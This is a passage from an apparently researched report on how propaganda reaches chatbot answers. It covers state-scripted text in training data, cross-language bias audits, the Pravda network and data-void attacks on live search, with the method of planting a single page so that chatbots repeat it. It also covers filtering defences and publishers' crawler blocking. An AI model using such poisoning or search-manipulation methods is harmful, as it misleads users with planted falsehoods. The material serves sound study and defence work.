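The four versions differed less on other questions. All of them gave a broadly positive answer when asked whether local elections in China are fair. The original model qualified its answer with "a certain extent", the version trained on unscripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval, and the version trained on ordinary web text wrongly described a multi-party system.

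The comparison between scripted and unscripted news matters most, because both come from the same Chinese press and cover similar events. If Chinese writing were simply more favorable to China than English writing is, both kinds of news should have had much the same effect. The difference between their effects probably understates the state's influence, since censors also limit what the unscripted articles can report.

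The experiment is less informative about how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot. Llama 2 was trained on the state text at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced more by text they see later in training. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of words of other material. The effect of the scripted news also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training can undo part of what a model learned from planted text.

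Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean. Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean share progressively fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models process, with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. So if commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

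### The same questions in two languages

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues tested that prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each answer into the other language, and nine research assistants, who didn't know each answer's original language, chose the one more favourable to its subject. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from chance.

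The researchers then had language models judge answers to 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. These percentages measure how often the answer in Chinese was more favourable, even if only slightly, and not how many answers were propaganda.

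Researchers' questions can be more pointed than those users type, so the fifth study used questions that real people had asked. It drew 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Another 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

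The researchers' figures from a hand-checked sample imply that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language WildChat conversations opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those prompts asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. A slanted answer to a writing request can therefore reach people who never used the chatbot.

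### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, the researchers tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This threshold excludes languages such as English and Arabic, in which many governments and independent publishers write, but includes Vietnamese, Turkish and Swedish. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to two GPT and two Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score in the Reporters Without Borders World Press Freedom Index.

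The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. Results were similar when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Five other measures of media freedom gave broadly similar results.

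This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. To check whether models are just more positive about everything in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China instead of the speakers' own country. The relationship mostly disappeared, though models tended to be somewhat more positive about China in the languages of less free countries. A shortage of text in small languages might also matter, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, because Icelandic and Estonian are small languages too and their countries have fairly free presses.

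### Other explanations, and the newer models

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of the studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data fits all six best. This inference is reasonable for China, where they found the text in a corpus and traces of it in commercial models, and showed that training on it shifts answers. For the other 37 countries, their only evidence is the difference in answers between languages.

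The studies show much more about text that governments add than about text they remove. Nobody trained a model on a Chinese corpus with the censored criticism put back, which would be hard because much of that criticism was never written. The cross-national comparison doesn't separate the two effects, because governments in countries with the least free press generally both add and remove text.

The comparisons also don't establish which answer is more accurate. They use English as the baseline, but English-language text has its own slant, and a more favourable answer in Chinese could sometimes be fairer than the English one. Other evidence can settle a question such as whether China is a democracy, but it is much less clear what an undistorted answer would be to "What is your view on the central bank?", one of the prompts used.

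Developers' own rules can also make chatbots treat countries differently. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test in which researchers for Meta's Oversight Board sent requests from Australia asking ten models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. In some refusals, the models' written reasoning cited laws against insulting a king. This problem is separate from favourable training text, although a user may experience both as reluctance to criticise the same governments.

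The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and most of the commercial models it covered had been retired by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several studies on newer ones. Their *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finds that all nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. This time the researchers used a panel of six judging models and left out questions that a model had refused in either language, because a refusal usually loses to a real answer regardless of the answer's politics. This excluded 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

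DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows why the gap between languages can mislead. Its Chinese answer was the more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, which looks better than the scores of several American models in the original paper. The reason is that its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. The *Cross-Model Audit* corrects for this by comparing models with each other in the same language and placing all of them on one scale, under a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model:

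probability that i is judged more favourable than j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Each π is the strength of one model in one language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on China was about 40 times the average, so it would be judged more favourable than an average competitor about 98% of the time (40/41). A small gap between languages is reassuring only if the English answers are sound.

The *Cross-National Audit* also found the link between press freedom and favourable answers in newer models, though refusals again complicated the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the models did not all answer the same questions.

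The researchers report that newer and larger models have memorised more state phrases than the old ones. However, according to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were instructed to continue the text directly and could write up to 256 tokens, while the old models could write only 64. The scoring now looks for the best match anywhere in the output, so a longer output has more chances to match. Larger models generally memorise more, but these changes may have inflated the increase.

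### Russian propaganda in Common Crawl

China's scripted news was mainly meant for Chinese readers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles, seems to be aimed at language models. Researchers call this practice LLM grooming. The network's pages can reach chatbots through live search. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at whether they are also entering training data.

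Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to collect. Still, 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of some 2 billion pages. The share is more worrying on narrow subjects that few other sites cover, and in languages with less text.

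DFRLab tested what a model had learned in training by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and letting it continue. This version of Meta's model has had no post-training, so it extends whatever text it receives. But its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether any model had learned from them.

The lab had more success with an older article, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, that promoted the false story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word.

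Two other operations had less success with their websites, for different reasons:

- Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, had nearly 10,000 archived pages from its site Reliable Russian News, but Llama reproduced none of the text that the lab tried. Meta's filters may have removed it.
- Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages.

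Glassbridge's press releases don't depend on web scripts, and Llama reproduced a press release about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War almost verbatim. It also recalled phone numbers and addresses from announcements by public relations firms linked to the network. Web design seems to have mattered more here than the number of pages.

The audit shows that propaganda gets into a major source of training text and that at least one large model memorised some of it, but not that this changed the model's answers. A model can recite RT's article when given its first sentence and still reject the biolabs story when a user asks about it, and DFRLab didn't test ordinary questions. The audit also can't establish whether Llama learned the article from Common Crawl or from copies elsewhere. A model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text wasn't in its training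 data, because models can recite so little of what they train on.

DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew chatbots' future answers. It also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that number comes from tests of trigger phrases, not propaganda.

### Filtering propaganda out

DFRLab recommends that developers search archives such as Common Crawl and remove harmful material before training. The Latvian company Tilde has tried this with Russian propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, trained on public web corpora that include CulturaX.

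Tilde first removed pages in every language from blacklisted websites, which it regards as a legal obligation. The blacklist includes Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, and the Pravda network. This filtering takes few resources and is easy to explain, but it only catches sites that someone has already identified. Only 12% of copies of Chinese state text appear on known government or news sites. If Russian state text spreads the same way, a blacklist will miss most of it.

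The researchers still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They sorted that text into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to appear together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, removing about 5% of the Russian documents.

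Bergmanis and colleagues cite Russian law to justify removing Russian text on some subjects from the training data. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and since 2023 the state has further restricted what people can publish about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects is therefore one-sided, and removing a few propaganda sites wouldn't restore the missing views. With the Russian text removed, the model learns about these subjects from languages in which people can disagree in public.

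This method is blunt because it groups pages by subject, whatever their stance, so an exiled journalist's report on the war could be deleted along with a state broadcaster's. The researchers warn that with strict filtering, the model may lose some of the social and cultural nuance found in places such as Russian forums. Filtering also gives the developer a good deal of power over information, since it has to decide which subjects are too distorted to keep.

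No one knows whether the filtering worked. Tilde didn't train a second model on the unfiltered text, which would have been very expensive, and hasn't tested the finished model for political bias. Bergmanis and colleagues point out that no suitable test exists for most of the model's languages, and warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. A direct check would be to ask the model about the war in Russian and in Latvian, much as Waight and colleagues compared Chinese and English, and see whether its answers differ less between the two languages than those of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

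## How planted web pages reach answers through live search

A chatbot with live search can find a false page published yesterday, however carefully its developer filtered the training data. Developers accept this risk because, without search, their models have so little information about recent events. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on claims about facts that had changed since the models were trained. Without search, the models judged between 46% and 58% of the claims correctly, about as well as tossing a coin.

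### How search results become one answer

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. Ulvexa is made up, so the model's training data contains nothing about it and the model has to search. It may run several rounds of queries, perhaps starting with "Ulvexa safety children", before combining content from some of the pages into a few paragraphs, usually with links.

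Chatbots can retrieve many more pages than they cite. When researchers gave ChatGPT deliberately difficult research questions and examined its search logs, they found that it had cited 229 pages and retrieved another 9,358 without citing them. Guerra and colleagues call a page "cited" if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, "used" if the content appears without a link, "listed" if only the link appears, and "absent" if neither does. Users have almost no chance of noticing a "used" page, because the answer doesn't link to it.

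An ordinary page of search results for Ulvexa might show a shop, two unfamiliar blogs and a forum thread, but no health agency or newspaper. Many people would take that as a reason for caution. A chatbot can use the same pages to write a calm paragraph about safety, and the parent can't see that the search found no better sources.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic or search phrase with little or no reliable material online. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem in 2019 as it affected search engines. After a 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people who searched for the town's name before any official information was available found posts that falsely blamed left-wing groups.

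Voids form around breaking news, but also around newly coined terms, old terms that reliable writers have stopped using, and unusual wordings of familiar subjects. In 2018, a search for "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned quite different pages from a search for "Vatican sexual abuse". Loaded questions such as "did the Holocaust happen?" can also lead into a void, since few reliable pages address the subject in those words.

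A false page has to compete with many accurate ones on a well-covered subject, but on a subject with little coverage it may be the only page that matches the query. People usually search for such a subject because someone has led them to it. For example, someone in a parents' forum writes that only Ulvexa helped their child and urges others to look it up, and the parents who do so think of it as their own research.

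### One planted page per void

Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids to measure how often a single planted page gets into an answer. They invented harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Before publishing, they checked what ChatGPT could find on each subject to confirm that the void was real. They then published one page per claim. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers (56 × 3 × 3).

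The planted pages turned up in 156 answers, or 31%. The chatbots cited the page in 144 of these, used it without a link in five and only listed it in seven. The largest difference came from how easily search engines could find the host site:

| Host site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site in Google's index | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
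| New site left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the third group, the overall rate is 42%. Neither 31% nor 42% is an estimate of how often ordinary users come across planted pages. Both rates depend on how many pages the researchers put on each kind of site, and every question already contained the term or claim that a propagandist would want people to look up.

The user's tone made little difference. Planted content appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. Adding page features that earlier research had linked to more chatbot citations also did little to help planted content appear. For tone, choice of chatbot and these page features, the researchers could rule out effects that would double or halve the odds of planted content appearing (the chance that it appears divided by the chance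 that it doesn't). Halving the odds would reduce a 31% rate to about 18%. Asking sceptically could still have a smaller benefit, which a study with 56 voids could easily miss.

On average, the choice of chatbot made little difference because differences between the sites roughly cancelled out. On the established site, Gemini included planted content twice as often as ChatGPT did for the same 20 claims. On the indexed new sites, ChatGPT included it three times as often as Gemini. A user would have had to know in advance where the false page was to gain by switching chatbots.

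The type of void mattered more. Claims attached to breaking news got through most often, and those attached to questions that presupposed a conspiracy got through least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search favours newer pages and that loaded questions trigger the chatbots' safeguards, but they didn't test either explanation. The factors they measured also didn't explain why some claims succeeded or failed.

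Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 (26.8%) carried some warning, such as a remark that the claim was unverified. The user's tone did affect how often warnings appeared, with 41% of these answers carrying one after sceptical questions and 16% after neutral ones. Across the experiment, 109 of 504 answers (about 22%) passed on planted content with no warning.

The researchers planted only one page for each claim. A larger campaign could well be more effective, because several pages on different sites might appear to confirm one another.

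### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, had demonstrated the same weakness in February 2026. He published a joke ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

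In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explained why he thinks this is worse than the old tricks for fooling search engines. People who read on his personal website that he is the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist may suspect that he is biased, but they often won't check the source when a chatbot tells them the same thing.

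The answers changed after Germain's story ran. When Gizmodo asked Google a similar question, the AI Overview replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions, with the technology writer Kara Swisher at the top. When then asked for real information, it named Germain but dismissed the claim as coming from one misleading or humorous source.

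The correction seems to have been narrow. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for another of Germain's inventions, a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop, and the AI Overview described the imaginary officers as real. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the hot-dog title with her own page and failed. Germain guesses that his BBC article had strengthened his position by repeating the claim, even though it explained that the claim was false.

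### The dispute over LLM grooming

One web page is enough to plant a joke about hot dogs in a chatbot's answers, but the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 on about 150 seemingly independent sites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites produce little original content and republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials.

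The alarm about LLM grooming largely goes back to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time, and argued that the network was aiming at chatbots rather than human readers. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but it does not show that the network had carried it out.

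That same month, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also reported Pravda material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not disclose the network's links to Russia.

Accounts of the NewsGuard audit often blurred the two ways planted pages can affect a chatbot's answers, live search and training data. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of "retrieved data", which suggests live search, while Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) put training data in its headline. The distinction matters because a developer can stop fetching a site immediately but can't easily remove what a model has already learned. Pravda pages have entered Common Crawl, but nobody has yet shown that training on them changed a chatbot's answers.

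*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) compares the grooming explanation with a simpler one, data voids. If the network had groomed the models, Pravda links would turn up in answers to all sorts of questions about the war, whereas data voids would make them cluster in answers about obscure details that no reliable outlet had covered.

On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five of the questions came from a NewsGuard report, including "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Three concerned well-known propaganda themes, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five concerned very specific claims from pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing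 biological weapons in Armenia.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The three general questions produced no Pravda links, NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the very specific questions produced 20, as we would expect if data voids were the cause. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 links, while ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network.

Of the 34 answers with a Pravda link, four used it to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds expressed caution or connected the claim to disinformation, but a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

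Data voids explain the links to Pravda sites better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support, so the others may have come from different websites, training text or hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out hallucination, though they doubt that several chatbots would invent the same answer to the same question.

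They also argue, less convincingly, that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes whatever pro-Kremlin sources put out. But a network that republishes everything will cover obscure subjects too, and propagandists create voids whenever they invent a detail that nobody else has a reason to write about. Lawfare gives the example of false stories that Zelensky used stolen Western aid to buy a hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht called "My Legacy". Once fringe sites have repeated those names often enough, a search that combines them with Zelensky's is likely to find the lie. Guerra and colleagues have since shown that someone can deliberately exploit a void with one page.

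The Manchester and Bern results are strong evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots generally say about Ukraine, but much weaker evidence against the idea that propagandists benefit from data voids, whether intentionally or not.

### Chatbots against search engines

A fair test of live search also needs a comparison with the search engines people used before. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR ran the same questions through four search engines and collected the AI summaries that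 three of them displayed.

After Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot tested with the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" rejected its premise, and so did Google's AI Overview.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the false claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three conditions about three-quarters of the time. Answers that met only some of them counted as muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which a propaganda video had imitated, and did not mention doubts until its sixth paragraph.

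NPR compared chatbots with search engines by how often each failed outright to challenge a false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if the user would have clicked on a bad one. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard was lenient toward search engines.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and they left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

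Chatbots can sometimes do research that a list of links leaves to the user. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish. He recommends asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence, which in his experience usually improves the answer.

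### Why the three tests disagree

| Test | When | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network, put to ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, put to four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| NPR | July 2026 | 30 questions, half of them leading, put to six chatbots | About 75% debunked the story |

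NewsGuard's alarming figure is fairly close to NPR's reassuring one. The chatbots debunked the claims in three-quarters of NPR's questions and failed or gave muddled answers to about a quarter, which isn't far below NewsGuard's third. However, the two scoring systems differ. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard's 2025 audit counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. They also say that NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its coding rules, so outsiders can't work out how much this inflated the figure.

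The choice of questions can greatly change the measured rate. In the 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues, Pravda links appeared in 8% of all answers. Leaving out the three general questions, which never produced such a link, raises the rate to 11%, and asking only general questions would have reduced it to zero. Someone who asks broadly about the war is therefore unlikely to receive a Pravda link, but the risk is much greater for someone who asks about an odd detail they saw on social media.

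The wording of the questions also affects the results. Alyukov and colleagues used only neutral questions and requested a "yes" or "no", which makes it easy for a chatbot to reject the claim. They also asked for a list of sources, which may have produced more links than an ordinary conversation would. Half of NPR's questions were worded as if the false story were true. Alyukov and colleagues describe NewsGuard's 2025 prompts as obscure and designed to get past safety filters.

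Both the chatbots and the web changed between the tests. Alyukov and colleagues asked their five NewsGuard questions almost seven weeks after NewsGuard publicised its findings, so a chatbot searching in April could have found debunkings that weren't available to the ones NewsGuard tested. Companies also respond to published failures. Microsoft no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Anyone who repeats NPR's test will probably get better results for that reason alone.

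Audit results vary partly by chance. When Alyukov and colleagues put the same question to several copies of Gemini, the answers differed on the false claim 17% of the time on average, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. Auditors who ask each question only once could therefore get a noticeably different score for Gemini on another day.

The problem did not necessarily end in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in July that Gemini and other chatbots had cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions, when researchers from the British think tank Demos asked about its stories. One story claimed that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Demos drew its 50 narratives from ten of the outlet's articles, so its questions were specific, like those that had produced Pravda links a year earlier.

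### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to stop a chatbot from fetching known propaganda sites. NPR used several existing public lists to identify state-controlled media in its results. Blocking would probably have removed most of the Pravda links that Copilot produced. But the network of 150 sites can add more sites, and other websites copy its material. DFRLab found citations to Pravda on Wikipedia, which developers are unlikely to block. A list of propaganda sites also wouldn't have included Germain's personal website.

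Developers can instead rank sources, so that a chatbot favours pages with a good record. Guerra and colleagues' least visible pages appeared in none of 135 answers, which suggests that indexing and ranking already keep out a lot of material. Google has also acted against companies that publish lists of the best products and put their own first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports a 38% drop in how often AI Overviews cite such lists. When AI answers did use one, 83% left out the company that had written it. These findings come from Lily Ray, the search consultant who also tipped off Germain.

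Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) points to Cornell Tech research on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source. Ranking is also limited, because it can only put a bad page below a better one, and in a data void there may be no better page. Requiring two or more sources to agree has the same problem, and a network of seemingly independent sites can supply the agreement.

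Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Reliable publishers can make up for that shortage. Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once the fact-checks enter its training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications by known influence operations. Even one published fact-check could be enough to move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it.

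Fact-checks also improve answers through live search, if the search finds them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a study led by Matthew DeVerna, tested models against verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the study asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. The researchers concluded that web search should prioritize high-quality fact-checks, and doubted that better general reasoning alone would make models reliable fact-checkers.

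The weakness of this approach is that fact-checkers can't answer a claim until they hear about it, and by then people have already been asking chatbots about it. Breaking news was the most successful kind of void in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, and it also gives fact-checkers the least time. Propagandists can invent details faster than anyone can investigate them, and fact-checkers have good reason to ignore a claim that hardly anyone has seen. If Germain is right about his BBC article, a debunking may even make the original claim easier to find.

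A chatbot can also decline to answer. Microsoft did something similar when it withdrew its AI summaries for NPR's failed queries, leaving users with ordinary links. Declining works well for questions about supplements that don't exist. But if developers applied it to every subject with little coverage, chatbots would refuse many honest questions about rare diseases, small towns or minority languages. Guerra and colleagues warn that distinguishing planted disinformation from niche or emerging views may require human judgment.

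They prefer to restore some of the clues that a merged answer hides. A chatbot could tell the parent that it found only one page about Ulvexa, on a site with no connection to any health authority. Google already shows warning banners, though inconsistently, for some searches that hit data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues propose passing those warnings on to chatbots. The warning would have to come near the top of the answer because, as Wack said of answers like Meta AI's, a caveat is of little use if readers have to scroll through several paragraphs of disinformation to reach it.

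## How publishers and platforms decide what chatbots can read and cite

Accurate reporting can correct a false page only if the chatbot can read that reporting. Many news organisations have told AI companies not to access their articles, which affects chatbots' answers even though the publishers have written nothing false. Search companies also affect those answers by ranking pages, and web hosts do so by setting blocking rules that site owners may never look at.

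### How a website keeps AI companies out

Site owners usually control crawlers with robots.txt, a text file at the root of the site. Each entry names a crawler and lists what it may visit. To ask OpenAI's GPTBot to stay off the whole site, for example, the owner writes the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". Compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites research showing that the major AI crawlers generally obey the file if their owners say they will, but it also cites reports of crawlers that ignored it.

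Crawlers do different jobs, and a publisher usually names each one separately. GPTBot gathers training text, ChatGPT-User fetches a page while answering someone's question, and CCBot collects pages for the Common Crawl archive. The researchers counted 63 such names. Google-Extended is a label rather than a separate crawler. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), publishers use it to tell Google whether it may use their pages to train future Gemini models or to inform answers in the Gemini app.

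That label doesn't cover the AI Overviews in Google's search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that in spring 2026 a publisher could keep a page out of Overviews only with settings that also affected how the page appeared in ordinary search.

A site can also block any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. This is firmer than a request, but a crawler can use a false name, and blocking a company's crawler may also remove the site from that company's search results. Paywalls often leave a crawler with only the headline and opening paragraphs.

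Publishers who think a company has ignored their wishes can ban its crawler or take legal action. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was disobeying robots.txt, 26 sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample went from letting it read some of their pages to banning it completely. The New York Times, which had already sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, later sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. Other publishers, and sometimes the same ones, sell developers licences to access their content.

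The site owner doesn't always make these choices. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes owners who write their own robots.txt file from those who copy one, switch on a setting or choose a web platform that supplies one. It cites an estimate that publishing software and search-optimisation tools generate at least a tenth of all robots.txt files.

### Do reliable sites block more often?

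Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and bias. Among sites that had a robots.txt file in 2025, 60.0% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. When working sites without the file are included, the figures are about 58% and 7%.

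Reputable sites blocked AI crawlers faster than misinformation sites did. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, and by January 2024 half did. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. By then, 52.5% of reputable sites barred GPTBot and 45.3% barred ChatGPT-User, which means many were blocking live search as well as training.

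Other counts of news sites are in the same range. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a finding that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of the publishers sampled had blocked an AI crawler at some point, while fewer than 10% of the top retailers blocked AI crawlers.

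Factors other than reliability may explain part of the difference. Four of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach barred an AI crawler, a much higher rate than 9%, though the sample is tiny. Larger publishers have more staff to maintain these files and more valuable archives to protect. The ratings mainly cover English-language outlets.

Reputable and misinformation sites also differ much less in what they actually block. The researchers requested each site's homepage under the name ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both, only one had disallowed both in robots.txt. Perhaps their hosting or security services blocked the requests by default. The 60-to-9 comparison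 is good evidence of what publishers want, but it probably overstates the difference in what AI companies can fetch.

### Whether blocking makes answers worse

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't test the effect on answers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) comes closer by comparing models trained with and without the text of sites that had opted out. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, which is unsurprising for well-known facts because they appear on many sites that don't block anyone. The researchers did find gaps in what they call knowledge of veracity and in structural formats. They also found that opt-outs had not changed the make-up of the training corpus much by January 2025.

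Obscure facts are more exposed to publishers' restrictions. While adapting an older test of factual knowledge into *SimpleQA Verified*, researchers at one stage removed 809 of the 2,664 remaining questions (30.4%) because their reference pages belonged to publishers who had restricted AI companies' access. A model could still learn many of those facts elsewhere, so it wouldn't necessarily get 30% of the questions wrong. But the test can no longer detect any harm the restrictions cause, because it leaves out the questions most likely to reveal it.

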